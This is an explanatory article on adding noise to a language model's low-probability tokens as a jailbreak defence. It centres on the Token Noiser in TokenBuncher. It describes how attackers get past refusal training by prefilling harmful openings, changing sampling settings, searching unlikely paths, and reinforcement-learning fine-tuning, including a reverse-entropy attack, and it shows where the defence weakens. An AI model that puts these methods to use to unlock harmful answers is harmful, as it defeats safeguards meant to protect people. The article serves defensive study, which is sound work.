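# Adding randomness to a language model's low-probability tokens as a safety measure

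## What are low-probability tokens, and what is the proposal?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before producing each token, it assigns a probability to every one of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary. At a typical step, a few tokens share nearly all the probability, and these are called the head of the distribution. The thousands of others, each very unlikely, are called the tail.

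Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, which tends to make the opening words of a harmful answer low-probability tokens. One proposed safety measure is to add randomness to the low-probability tokens and leave the likely ones unchanged. Ordinary answers seldom use low-probability tokens, so people asking ordinary questions should notice little difference. Forcing the model away from a refusal does rely on these tokens, so anyone who tries it would get nonsense instead of help.

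The best-documented version is the Token Noiser, one half of a larger defence presented in *TokenBuncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2026). It trains the randomness into the model's weights and does not change the procedure for generating text. A different design would add fresh randomness at every step of generation, but nobody seems to have published a test of it.

### From scores to text

At each step the model computes a logit, a raw score, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

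p(i) = exp(uᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / t)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and t is the temperature, which has no effect when it equals 1.

Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of six tokens and is about to produce the first token of its reply to a dangerous request. The logits below are invented, and the probabilities are calculated from them using the formula.

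| Token | Logit | Probability at t = 1 | At t = 0.5 | At t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 6 | 70.0% | 87.9% | 50.2% |
| Sorry | 5 | 25.8% | 11.9% | 30.5% |
| As | 3 | 3.5% | 0.2% | 11.2% |
| Sure | 1 | 0.47% | 0.004% | 4.1% |
| Here | 0 | 0.17% | under 0.001% | 2.5% |
| Lamp | −1 | 0.06% | under 0.001% | 1.5% |

"I", "Sorry" and "As" open a refusal ("I can't help with that", "As an AI model..."). "Sure" and "Here" open a compliant answer, and "Lamp" stands in for the thousands of words that make no sense at this point. Each extra point of logit multiplies a token's probability relative to the others by about 2.7, so "I", whose logit is five points higher than that of "Sure", is about 148 times as likely. Because an exponential never reaches zero, softmax has to give some probability even to tokens that could not realistically come next, as *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators*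 (2022) points out. This is why the distribution has a tail.

Temperature sharpens or flattens the whole distribution. The combined probability of the three unlikely tokens falls from 0.7% to less than 0.01% at t = 0.5 and rises to about 8% at t = 2.

A decoding procedure then picks a token and appends it to the text, and the model computes new logits for the next position. The simplest procedure is greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, here "I". Sampling instead picks a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. With plain sampling at temperature 1, the toy model would open with "Sure" about once in 210 replies.

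Plain sampling works badly for long texts. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) used it to continue passages with GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, and got text that was incoherent and almost unrelated to the context. They attributed this to the tail, where each token is very unlikely but there are so many that together they come up too often. If the tail held 0.7% of the probability at every step, as in the toy example, a passage of 200 tokens would have roughly a three in four chance of containing at least one tail token, and every later token would have to follow on from it.

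The usual remedy is truncation, which discards the tail before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. With k = 2, the toy model can only open with "I" (now 73%) or "Sorry" (27%). Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p. With p = 0.95, that set is again "I" and "Sorry", which total 95.8%. With p = 0.99, it also includes "As". The advantage of top-p is that the number of tokens it keeps changes with the context. Holtzman and colleagues found that the set worth keeping ranges from a single token to about a thousand, so any fixed k will be too strict at some steps and too loose at others. In the toy model, k = 5 would keep both "Sure" and "Here".

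How widely the probability is spread has its own measure, entropy:

H = −Σᵢ p(i) ln p(i)

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. With six tokens, it is highest when all six are equally likely, at 1.79. The toy distribution has an entropy of 0.76 at temperature 1, 0.38 at temperature 0.5 and 1.24 at temperature 2. Entropy matters because the other half of TokenBuncher trains the model towards very low entropy on harmful requests, so that a single refusal token has nearly all the probability and every other token is in the low-probability tail.

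The tokens in the tail change at every step, so the tail is not a fixed list of rare or bad words. "Lamp" is a likely token after "She switched on the", and "Sure" is a likely opening when the request is harmless. Any scheme for scrambling the tail therefore has to work on the probabilities in a given context rather than remove words from the vocabulary.

### What scrambling is meant to do

Refusal training is fine-tuning that makes a refusal the likely response to a harmful request. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply despite that training. The attack success rate is the share of attack prompts that get the model to comply. Some papers, such as *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2024), estimate it by having another language model judge the answers.

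Suppose an attack on the toy model fully suppresses the refusal, so that the probabilities of "I", "Sorry" and "As" drop to zero. The other three tokens held only 0.7% of the probability before the attack, but softmax rescales them to sum to 100%. "Sure" now has 67%, "Here" 24% and "Lamp" 9%. Rescaling preserves their order, so the attacker gets a distribution in which sensible continuations are still more likely than senseless ones.

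Scrambling aims to destroy it. If the same 0.7% is divided at random, "Lamp" might get 0.40%, "Here" 0.21% and "Sure" 0.10%. Before any attack, the model still opens more than 99% of replies with a refusal. After the same attack, it opens with "Lamp" 56% of the time and with "Sure" only 14%. This six-token example understates the effect, because senseless candidates outnumber sensible ones by thousands to one in a real vocabulary. A shuffle that treated them all equally would leave the sensible ones with almost no probability, and the attacker would face the same odds again at the next token.

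This arithmetic assumes that the attack lowers the probability of the refusal and does not otherwise change the tail. An attack that specifically raises the probability of "Sure" gets past the shuffle at this step. Noise at later steps might still spoil the answer, but not if the harmful words have moved into the head once the reply has begun with "Sure", because shuffling the tail does not affect tokens in the head.

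### Training target or decoding step

The randomness can enter at two different points, and the choice decides who is able to remove it.

When noise is added during training, the developer builds a target distribution that gives the wanted token most of the probability and the unwanted tokens random shares, then adjusts the weights to bring the model's output closer to that target. No noise is added after training. The trained model has an altered tail, and anyone can run it with greedy decoding, top-p or any other procedure.

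Adding noise during decoding leaves the model's weights unchanged. At every step, the program that runs the model adds new random numbers to the logits or probabilities before it picks a token, so two runs on the same prompt get different noise. A truncation step after the noise is added may remove much of it.

The Token Noiser adds randomness during training. In Feng and colleagues' equations, the random numbers appear in a training loss, as part of the target that the model's probabilities are supposed to match, and the method adds nothing to the decoding procedure. Their introduction is less clear, because it says the Token Noiser perturbs low-logit tokens "when processing harmful queries", which a reader could take to mean that the noise is added as each query comes in.

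A company that serves a model through an interface controls both points, because it holds the weights and its own servers do the decoding. Customers have often been able to choose the temperature, top-k and top-p for their requests, but providers can withdraw that option. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request to Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error if it sets any of these three or supplies the opening words of the model's reply. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 not working with reusable prompts in responses api*, a poster quotes the company's guidance that the older GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p only with its reasoning effort set to "none". A provider with this much control could add live noise that no customer can switch off.

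Customers who can still change the sampling settings may be able to interfere with what the provider does during generation. For example, Anthropic watermarks the text output of some models, but text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 may lack the watermark if the request changes temperature, top-p or top-k from the default. A provider adding noise during generation would have to check whether changing these settings could similarly affect the noise.

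Some companies also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, so an attacker can change the weights without seeing them. The provider still controls the model, however, and Feng and colleagues note that it can add or restore a defence at any time.

When the weights are public, anyone who downloads the model runs the decoding on their own machine, so an attacker can leave out the few lines of code that add live noise. Trained-in noise travels with the weights, but an attacker may be able to remove it by training the model further, and the developer cannot repair it after release. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) require a defence for open models to hold even when the defender has no control left. They add that the developer of a closed model is in the same situation if its weights are stolen. So only the training version is a serious candidate for open models,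 while a hosted model could use either version or both.

### Noise in other places

Several other defences also use random noise, and surveys do not always separate them by what the noise alters. *DoubtProbe* (2026), for instance, groups SmoothLLM with SafeDecoding and RAIN because all three intervene while the model is generating. But SmoothLLM alters the prompt rather than directly changing the token probabilities. It makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, and returns an answer that agrees with the majority verdict on whether the jailbreak worked. This exploits a weakness in one type of jailbreak, the string of odd characters that an optimisation program appends to a request. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that altering such a string at a rate of 10%, by inserting random characters or overwriting a contiguous patch, can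 bring the attack success rate below 1%.

RESTA, the method of Hase and colleagues, adds noise one stage later, to the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers into which a model converts the tokens of the prompt. In their experiments, it runs ten noisy copies of the prompt in parallel and takes a majority vote on each of the first 20 tokens of the reply, then generates the rest without noise. RESTA therefore acts during decoding, although its noise is in the input, and the vote is meant to keep that noise out of the reply. When the tail is scrambled, by contrast, the attacker is supposed to see the noise.

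The same contrast shows up in *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (2026), which adds noise to the embeddings of selected prompt tokens to try to make a jailbroken model refuse again. At a strength of about 25 on the paper's scale, the model typically produces nonsense. That is too much noise for this method, which needs a clear refusal as its signal, but tail noise would succeed if it made the model answer a jailbreak with nonsense.

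RepNoise, proposed by Rosati and colleagues, is the defence most similar to the Token Noiser because it is also trained into the model's weights. It changes the model's internal representations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model reads a text. Training pushes the representations of harmful text towards random noise, so that later fine-tuning can recover little from them, while a separate term in the loss preserves performance on harmless text. The Token Noiser instead acts on the probabilities that the model outputs.

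## Why would harmful continuations be found among the unlikely tokens?

Adding noise to the low-probability tokens can only help if the tokens that would begin a harmful answer are among them and are still more likely than nonsense tokens. If "Sure" were no more likely than "Lamp", an attacker who suppressed the refusal would already get gibberish, and the noise would add nothing. Researchers have measured fairly well where compliant openings rank, but they have hardly measured how the low-probability tokens rank against each other, so the evidence for the second condition is indirect.

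### Refusals fill the head

Chat models refuse harmful requests in very similar words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave two open models the 330 harmful instructions of the HEx-PHI benchmark. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Google's Gemma 7B began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a later model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, refused 91 harmful prompts under greedy decoding, and 87 of the refusals opened with "I'm sorry, but I". *SDialog* (2025) puts the probability of "I" as the first token at about 0.95 on harmful requests, which leaves about 5% for all other first tokens, including those that would begin a compliant answer.

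The way models learn to refuse suggests why that remainder never reaches zero. When a developer trains a model on an example refusal, the loss at each position is −ln p(r), where r is the refusal token the model should produce. For any other token i, the slope of this loss with respect to the token's logit is

∂(−ln p(r)) / ∂uᵢ = p(i)

Each training step therefore pushes an unwanted token down in proportion to the probability it still has. A compliant opening at 30% gets a hard push. At 0.1% the push is 300 times weaker, so training more or less stops working on the token long before it disappears. (Real training adjusts weights that all the tokens share, so this only describes a tendency.)

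Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers that people prefer, has a similar limit. Qi and colleagues point out that the reward depends on answers the model itself generates. Once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening for the training to penalise.

### Only the first few tokens

The main claim of Qi and colleagues is that safety training changes a model's predictions mostly at the start of the reply. They call this shallow safety alignment. To measure it, they took harmful answers to the HEx-PHI instructions and compared, at each position, the next-token probabilities of a chat model (p) with those of its base model (q), the version that has had no safety training. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions agree:

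D(p‖q) = Σᵢ p(i) ln( p(i) / q(i) )

The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later, so after the first few words of a harmful answer, the chat model predicts the next word much as an untrained model would.

Such a model can still look safe. The probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. In the extreme case, training reduces the first token's probability to zero and leaves the probability of the rest at one. The whole answer then has probability zero, but the model would complete it with certainty if something else supplied the first token.

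When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases, and with 40 tokens it did so in 57.0%. Making the Llama base model begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% of the instructions. They also fine-tuned the chat model on 100 harmful examples, and the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after only six updates to the weights, with the largest changes at the first few tokens. Six updates are unlikely to have taught the model much about the subject matter, so it could probably already produce the harmful continuations, but only after an opening that had low probability.

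Tail scrambling is better suited to the opening of a reply than to what follows, because once a reply has started to comply, the next harmful word is often among the likely tokens. The Token Noiser's loss covers every token of the model's response to a harmful request, but that response is normally a refusal by the time the noise training starts. The loss therefore seldom directly trains the predictions that follow a compliant opening. It could still affect them indirectly, because all positions share the same weights.

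Training can make alignment deeper. Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off, after up to 100 tokens, and turns into a refusal. Supplying the opening of a harmful answer then worked in only 2.8% to 4.5% of cases, and the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar effect from training in stages. At positions 20 to 100, its method suppressed unsafe tokens by an average of 9.0 on the paper's scale, compared with 3.3 for standard direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. With this kind of training, harmful words would be in the tail at more positions, so scrambling could affect them at more positions, though it would also be less necessary.

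### Searching the unlikely paths

Anyone can look for harmful answers among the unlikely tokens by changing how the model samples. Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that changing temperature, top-k and top-p was enough to jailbreak many open models. Qi and colleagues repeated the attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and it succeeded on 54.9% of the HEx-PHI instructions and 84.3% of the prompts in Huang and colleagues' test set. The attack didn't alter the prompts or the weights, so the harmful answers must already have been in the model's distribution. After the deeper training, the rates fell to 11.3% and 1.0%.

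Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) made the search systematic in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* with a program called BOA. It first draws ten ordinary samples. If none is harmful, it explores the tree of possible replies, choosing evenly among the eligible candidates for the first 20 tokens so that refusals do not crowd out other replies. A reply counts if a judge model rates it a jailbreak and its probability is at least ε (10⁻⁴ by default) times that of an average reply of the same length. They ran BOA on 128 harmful prompts and eight models, with a limit of ten minutes per prompt, and compared it with plain sampling that processed the same number of tokens.

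| Model | Prompts with a harmful answer, BOA | Same, plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 (7B) | 95.3% | 91.4% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 34.4% | 32.0% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 24.2% | 11.7% |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 21.1% | 14.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 (32B) | 16.4% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 13.3% | 10.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 7.0% | 3.9% |

The BOA figures are lower bounds because 41% to 70% of the searches, depending on the model, ran out of time. Even so, plain sampling found most of what BOA found on six of the eight models and over half on Llama 2. Llama 3.1 (8B) was the only model on which more than half of the discoveries required deliberately searching unlikely paths.

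Varying ε on that model shows how improbable the harmful answers are. With ε = 1, which requires a harmful reply at least as probable as an average one, BOA succeeded on 16 of the 128 prompts. It succeeded on 31 with ε = 10⁻⁴ and on 40 with ε = 10⁻⁸. So the premise holds for many prompts but not all, since some harmful answers are about as likely as ordinary text. Any particular long reply is extremely improbable, so ε compares one reply with another and does not give the chance of getting a harmful answer. Lin, Suri and colleagues therefore read 10⁻⁴ too literally when they describe it as a jailbreak that might turn up once in 10,000 generations.

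The decoding procedure made a larger difference. BOA found harmful answers from Llama 3.1 (8B) for 24.2% of the prompts with default top-p sampling, and for more than 90% with top-k, whether k was 5, 10 or 20. Top-k keeps k tokens even when the refusal has nearly all the probability, so compliant tokens can apparently rank in the top five with a tiny probability. A scheme that randomised only the tokens ranked below the top ten would leave these unchanged, whereas the Token Noiser randomises every token except the intended one.

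At least one kind of safety training can apparently remove much of the harmful content from the tail, although ordinary safety training does not. Lin, Suri and colleagues also tested a model trained with latent adversarial training, in which the trainer disturbs the model's internal activations to provoke harmful behaviour and teaches the model to resist. BOA found no harmful answers under the default settings, and with k = 5 it found them for only 2.34% of the prompts.

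### Does the order of the tail survive?

Feng and colleagues state this half of the premise most directly. Before adding the Token Noiser, they trained a model only to minimise its entropy on harmful requests. They report that this lowered the total probability of all tokens other than the refusal but kept their relative structure, so harmful tokens soon took over once an attack weakened the refusal. Their illustration shows ten vocabulary tokens for one harmful request. The model also had artificially low entropy, so an ordinary chat model might behave differently.

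The slope formula above gives some reason to expect the same of ordinary refusal training. If one unwanted token, i, is more likely than another, j, training pushes i down faster. The gap between their logits therefore shrinks at a rate proportional to p(i) − p(j), which reaches zero when the two probabilities are equal. In this idealised picture, with small enough steps, a sensible continuation can lose most of its lead over a senseless one but cannot fall behind it. The argument does not apply to methods such as DPO, which also push down the specific words of a rejected answer. Those methods could in principle make "Sure" less likely than "Lamp", in which case adding noise would not destroy any useful order.

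Comparisons between base and chat models support the same conclusion, but they mostly cover the highest-ranked tokens. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) generated 1,000 answers with chat models and looked up where the base model ranked each chosen token. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. Words such as "sorry", "cannot" and "However" were among those whose rank had changed most. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found something similar after reinforcement learning for reasoning. At positions where the two models clearly disagreed, more than 80% of the new top tokens under one training method, and more than 90% under another, had been in the base model's top three. However, some tokens that rose to third place had ranked much lower in the base model. Neither study examines how thousands of very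 unlikely tokens rank against each other, and the second does not concern safety training.

The top-k result may be better evidence, although Lin, Suri and colleagues did not collect it for this purpose. If senseless tokens had outranked compliant ones in Llama 3.1, keeping the top five tokens would have produced mostly gibberish, but BOA found coherent harmful answers for nearly every prompt. This result covers only the most likely tokens in the tail, though those are enough for an attacker.

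### When compliance is already in the head

A successful jailbreak can change how a model ranks possible next tokens. In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) examined the token probabilities of several open models under attack and found that compliant openings dominated. In their example, an attack on Vicuna-7B makes "Sure" by far the most likely first token, while "I", "Sorry" and "As" remain lower in the ranking.

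In the toy model from the previous section, suppose an attack raises the logit of "Sure" from 1 to 8. Its probability becomes 84%, and the three refusal tokens share the other 16%. Scrambling every token except the most likely one leaves "Sure" at 84% and, in a vocabulary of realistic size, moves nearly all of the remaining 16% to nonsense tokens. The attack works as often as before, and the model produces gibberish in most of the cases where it would have refused.

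Lin, Suri and colleagues compared greedy decoding with BOA's search on prompts that existing jailbreak methods had produced. On Llama 3.1, greedy decoding gave a harmful answer for 25.0% of the prompts and BOA found one for 39.1%. On Qwen 3, the figures were 13.3% and 46.9%. Noise confined to the tail would not have changed the greedy answers, which account for roughly two thirds of the successes on Llama and a little over a quarter on Qwen. Such noise might help with the rest, which required at least one less likely token.

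Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, fit the premise less well. *First Token Matters* (2026) used the logit lens, which reads off the tokens a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. In the deep layers, openings such as "Okay" and "Alright" rose towards the top and refusal words sank, whether or not the model went on to refuse. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* found that refusal words rose instead in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not reason first. "Sorry" ranked first in none of 17 refusals at layer 18, in 14 at layer 22 and in all 17 at the last of the 28 layers. Opening a chain of thought with "Okay" does not commit the model to helping, so the choice between refusing and complying comes later, and noise added to the unlikely candidates for the first token cannot influence it.

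Compliant tokens can also become more likely without showing up in a greedy test. Developers train the Booster defence into a model to slow the progress of later harmful fine-tuning. In 2026, *The Safety Illusion of Greedy Decoding* described a failure it calls compliant leakage. After a fine-tuning attack, a Booster-protected model looks safe under greedy decoding but breaks down under sampling, because probability has shifted from refusal tokens to compliant ones, although a refusal token is still the most likely. In an invented example, if the refusal drops from 95% to 55% and "Sure" rises from 1% to 40%, greedy decoding refuses every time and plain sampling complies in two replies out of five. The paper's remedy penalises this leakage throughout the attack, and it reduced harmfulness under sampling.

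Adding live noise to the tail after such an attack would be too late, because a token with 40% probability is no longer in the tail. Noise trained into the model before the attack might work better. Booster does not control where the escaping probability goes, whereas the Token Noiser is meant to send it to nonsense.

### What else is in the tail

In the Vicuna example, the tail contained refusals, and other defences depend on them. Xu and colleagues' defence finds the refusal tokens that a jailbreak has made less likely and raises their probabilities again, which would be difficult if noise had already scrambled those probabilities. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) detects toxic prompts by adding up the probabilities of refusal words such as "Sorry" and "Cannot" at the first position. Even when this total is quite low, it can differ greatly between toxic and harmless prompts, and noise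 would obscure that difference.

The tail also contains ordinary good words. If a thousand tokens share 95% of the probability, as can happen at the most open-ended steps, they average just under 0.1% each, which is less than the 0.47% that "Sure" has in the toy model. A character name that suits a novel, or a correct but unusual adjective, can easily be less likely than a compliant opening to a dangerous request, so no fixed probability cut-off separates good words from harmful openings. The Token Noiser avoids a cut-off by applying its noise only to harmful requests during training, so it relies on the trained model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

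## What did the tests of the trained-in noise find?

The published tests of the Token Noiser all seem to come from Feng and colleagues, who designed it. Most of them measure TokenBuncher as a whole, which withstood nearly every attack. Only one comparison removes the Token Noiser and keeps the other half of the defence. Removing it hardly changed how often the model gave harmful answers under an ordinary attack, but the noise provided nearly all the protection against an attack aimed at the defence itself.

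### The attack

The attacker in these tests wants a model that answers harmful requests and is still capable enough to be useful. The attacker either has the weights or can fine-tune the model through a provider's interface, and has the resources to fine-tune an existing chat model but not to build one from a base model.

Their method, Harmful-RL, is reinforcement learning that rewards harmful answers. The model writes several answers, or rollouts, to each harmful question. A reward model scores how harmful they are, and an update to the weights makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The attacker needs a list of harmful questions but no harmful answers, whereas supervised fine-tuning needs both.

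Feng and colleagues took 4,000 questions from BeaverTails, a publicly available safety dataset, and used four rollouts per question in their main attack. Each run of about 100 steps took less than an hour on two H200 GPUs. They estimate that turning a base model into a comparable harmful assistant would cost 270 to 1,400 times as much. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2025), which proposes a different defence against malicious reinforcement learning, also gives an example of a fast attack, in which a model goes from complete refusal to detailed instructions for cracking WiFi passwords within 50 steps. Feng and colleagues call TokenBuncher the first effective defence against this kind of attack but do not compare it with that earlier proposal.

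The argument for worrying about reinforcement learning attacks is that they damage the model's other abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does. In tests on an undefended Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, supervised fine-tuning at a common learning rate made 65.5% of the model's answers harmful on one benchmark, but cut its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 89.4% to 33.2%. Harmful-RL, the reinforcement learning attack, made 78.6% of answers harmful and left GSM8K accuracy at 89.2%.

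The tests used four reinforcement learning algorithms, which differ mainly in what they compare an answer's score with. PPO uses a prediction from a second model. GRPO uses the average score of all the rollouts on the same question and divides the difference by the spread of their scores, while RLOO uses the average of the other rollouts. REINFORCE++ draws one answer per question and compares scores across the whole batch. If a model gives the same refusal in every rollout, GRPO and RLOO have no difference in score to learn from. The entropy half of TokenBuncher is meant to produce this situation.

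### What the scores measure

After each attack, the model answered the 400 requests in HarmBench and the 313 in StrongREJECT. A moderation model, BeaverDam-7B, labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and the Harmful Score is the percentage labelled unsafe. Llama-3.1-70B also gave most of the attacked models a Judge Score from 0 to 10 for how much their answers would help the person asking. It was instructed to give incoherent text a zero. BeaverDam also seems to label most gibberish safe, so neither score can distinguish a model that refuses from one that produces gibberish.

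The third test, WMDP-evil, measures whether the model can help with tasks that need expert knowledge. Feng and colleagues started with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They had another language model rewrite the questions so that the asker states a malicious purpose but the correct answer stays the same. They then kept only the questions that OpenAI's moderation filter flagged. Their sample question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The undefended Qwen model scores only 15% before any attack, which suggests that refusals count as wrong answers.

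### Results for the whole defence

The table shows Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after a GRPO attack, with each defence Feng and colleagues compared. RepNoise and Booster appeared in earlier sections. CTRAP and SEAM are meant to make harmful fine-tuning wreck the model's general ability. All figures are percentages, and lower is better for the defender.

| Defence | HarmBench, before attack | HarmBench, after | StrongREJECT, after | WMDP-evil, after |
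|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.75 | 45.00 | 78.59 | 65.37 |
| RepNoise | 6.00 | 48.50 | 75.40 | 62.33 |
| SEAM | 9.75 | 42.50 | 71.88 | 53.33 |
| Booster | 0.50 | 38.25 | 57.19 | 38.51 |
| CTRAP | 1.00 | 34.50 | 68.69 | 53.40 |
| TokenBuncher | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 7.96 |

With TokenBuncher, the attacked model gave three harmful answers on HarmBench and one on StrongREJECT. The results were similar for Qwen2.5-3B, Ministral-8B and the other three algorithms. The highest Harmful Score with TokenBuncher in any combination was 1.92%, while the undefended models scored between 42.75% and 86.27%. The paper's text gives TokenBuncher's average as 0.28%, but the scores in its table average 0.60%. Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model tested, scored at most 0.32%.

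Harmless fine-tuning did not remove the defence either. After Feng and colleagues trained the defended 3B model on number puzzles, maths problems or human preference data, attacks on it never produced a Harmful Score above 0.64%.

The other defences in the comparison were designed to resist supervised fine-tuning, and Feng and colleagues ran them with default settings, so the comparison mainly shows that they do not carry over to reinforcement learning. The test also favoured TokenBuncher, because the defender trained on 10,000 harmful questions from BeaverTails and the attacker's 4,000 came from the same dataset's training split. The main results therefore apply to an attacker whose questions closely resemble the defender's training questions.

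### Taking the noise out

The most important test of the noise is an ablation, which removes one component to see what changes. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with and without the Token Noiser and attacked both versions. The first attack was ordinary Harmful-RL. The second, which they call reverse entropy, used the harmfulness score plus the entropy of the model's output as the reward, so the model was also rewarded for being less predictable.

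| Model | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU-Pro | WMDP-evil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With noise, no attack | 0.00 | 0.00 | 87.60 | 72.80 | 56.11 | 8.09 |
| Without noise, ordinary attack | 1.25 | 2.24 | 89.00 | 73.60 | 57.22 | 46.67 |
| With noise, ordinary attack | 0.75 | 0.32 | 68.80 | 54.20 | 45.06 | 7.96 |
| Without noise, reverse entropy | 44.75 | 71.88 | 87.80 | 74.20 | 56.66 | 39.16 |
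| With noise, reverse entropy | 0.20 | 1.60 | 58.40 | 42.80 | 44.80 | 6.60 |

MATH is a harder set of maths problems and MMLU-Pro is a general knowledge test. The 0.20 is probably a misprint for 0.25, since one answer in 400 is 0.25% and every other HarmBench figure is a multiple of that.

Under the ordinary attack, the noise made little difference to the Harmful Scores. Models trained with and without it differed by two answers out of 400 on HarmBench and six out of 313 on StrongREJECT, though the paper reports only one trained model of each kind. The low scores in the main results must therefore come mostly from the entropy training. How Feng and colleagues did that training also mattered. The final method uses reinforcement learning that rewards the model for low entropy on harmful questions. An earlier version that minimised entropy directly, without a reward, scored 40.5% on HarmBench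 and 42.5% on StrongREJECT after the same attack.

The reverse entropy attack gives the best evidence that the noise helps. Without the noise, the attack returned the model almost to its undefended level on HarmBench (44.75% compared with 45.00%) and barely reduced its ability. The argument about the order of the tail predicts this, because once the entropy reward weakens the refusal, the harmfulness reward can select sensible answers. With the noise, the same attack brings up nonsense instead.

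Some of the answers were still coherent, however. The model with noise had a Judge Score of 2.45 on HarmBench after the reverse entropy attack, compared with 0.59 after the ordinary one. The maximum is 10, so at least 24% of the answers must have scored above zero, and the judge's instructions reserve such scores for coherent answers that attempt the request. BeaverDam flagged almost none of them. The undefended model averages 4.20 before any attack, so the judge clearly gives points to answers that BeaverDam does not flag, but BeaverDam's figure of 0.20% still makes the defence look more effective than it was.

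Feng and colleagues also kept the entropy bonus in the reward throughout, and the bonus keeps rewarding varied nonsense. They don't report what happens if the attacker starts with the bonus and later removes it.

### Refusal or inability?

The gap under the ordinary attack is largest on WMDP-evil, at 46.67% without noise and 7.96% with it. The model without noise still refused nearly everything on HarmBench and StrongREJECT, but it answered nearly half of WMDP-evil's malicious multiple-choice questions correctly, so its refusal was less secure than the Harmful Scores suggest.

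The low score with noise could reflect less accurate answers or fewer answers, because the score is the share of questions the model answers multiplied by its accuracy on those questions. Feng and colleagues interpret it as a loss of harmful capability, but the test cannot distinguish that from a model that keeps its knowledge and answers less often. If the attacked model with noise knows as much as the undefended attacked model, which scored 65.37%, and the undefended model answered every question, then a score of 7.96% means that the model with noise answers about one question in eight. If it has lost all relevant knowledge and guesses, the same score means that it answers about one in three. The defended model also scored 8.09% before the attack, when it was presumably refusing.

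Results on the harmless benchmarks suggest that lost knowledge is the smaller part of the explanation. The attacked model with noise scores 21% to 26% lower, in relative terms, than the attacked model without it on GSM8K, MATH and MMLU-Pro, but 83% lower on WMDP-evil. If the noise had only reduced general ability by about a quarter, the WMDP-evil score would have been around 35%. The rest of the gap probably comes from refusals and from garbling that is specific to harmful requests. Testing the attacked model on the original, neutrally worded WMDP questions would help to settle this, but Feng and colleagues do not report doing so.

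The paper's examples of replies after the attack are consistent with a mixture of refusals and noise. When asked how to make a drug more potent, the defended model begins a refusal that breaks down halfway into words joined by underscores. When asked about a poison, it refuses in mangled Dutch. When asked for a phishing page, it prints a long string of hexadecimal digits and some software version numbers.

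After the attack, the model still worked and solved 68.8% of GSM8K problems, about 19 percentage points fewer than before, so "collapse", Feng and colleagues' word for the intended effect on general ability, is too strong. The damage would still put off some attackers. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on model weights, counts an attack only if it lowers the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10%. The ordinary attack on TokenBuncher lowered that score by 20%, so it would have failed by this standard even if the model had become fully compliant.

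### Does it need to be random?

The ablation shows that the Token Noiser as a whole helps against reverse entropy, but it doesn't isolate the effect of randomness. Only 1% of the Token Noiser's target is noise, and the other 99% is on the refusal token, so removing it also removes extra training to repeat the refusal.

The random numbers are also new at every training step. Averaged over many steps, each unwanted token gets the same share, so the average target is a flat tail with no randomness. A model trained directly towards a flat tail might resist the attack just as well, because a flat tail has no useful order either. Feng and colleagues did not test this. They also report results for only a 1% noise level and ran the ablation on only one model, so it is hard to say how much the result depends on either choice.

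### Where the defence gave way

Feng and colleagues tried several other ways to get around TokenBuncher on the 7B model, and most of them failed. Raising the sampling temperature during the attack produced a Harmful Score of at most 3.12%, and at a temperature of 1.7 random characters began to appear in the rollouts. Using 8 or 16 rollouts per question did no better, and neither did extending the attack to 500 steps. Hiding the harmful questions among nine times as many maths problems produced a Harmful Score of 0.25% on HarmBench and 0% on StrongREJECT.

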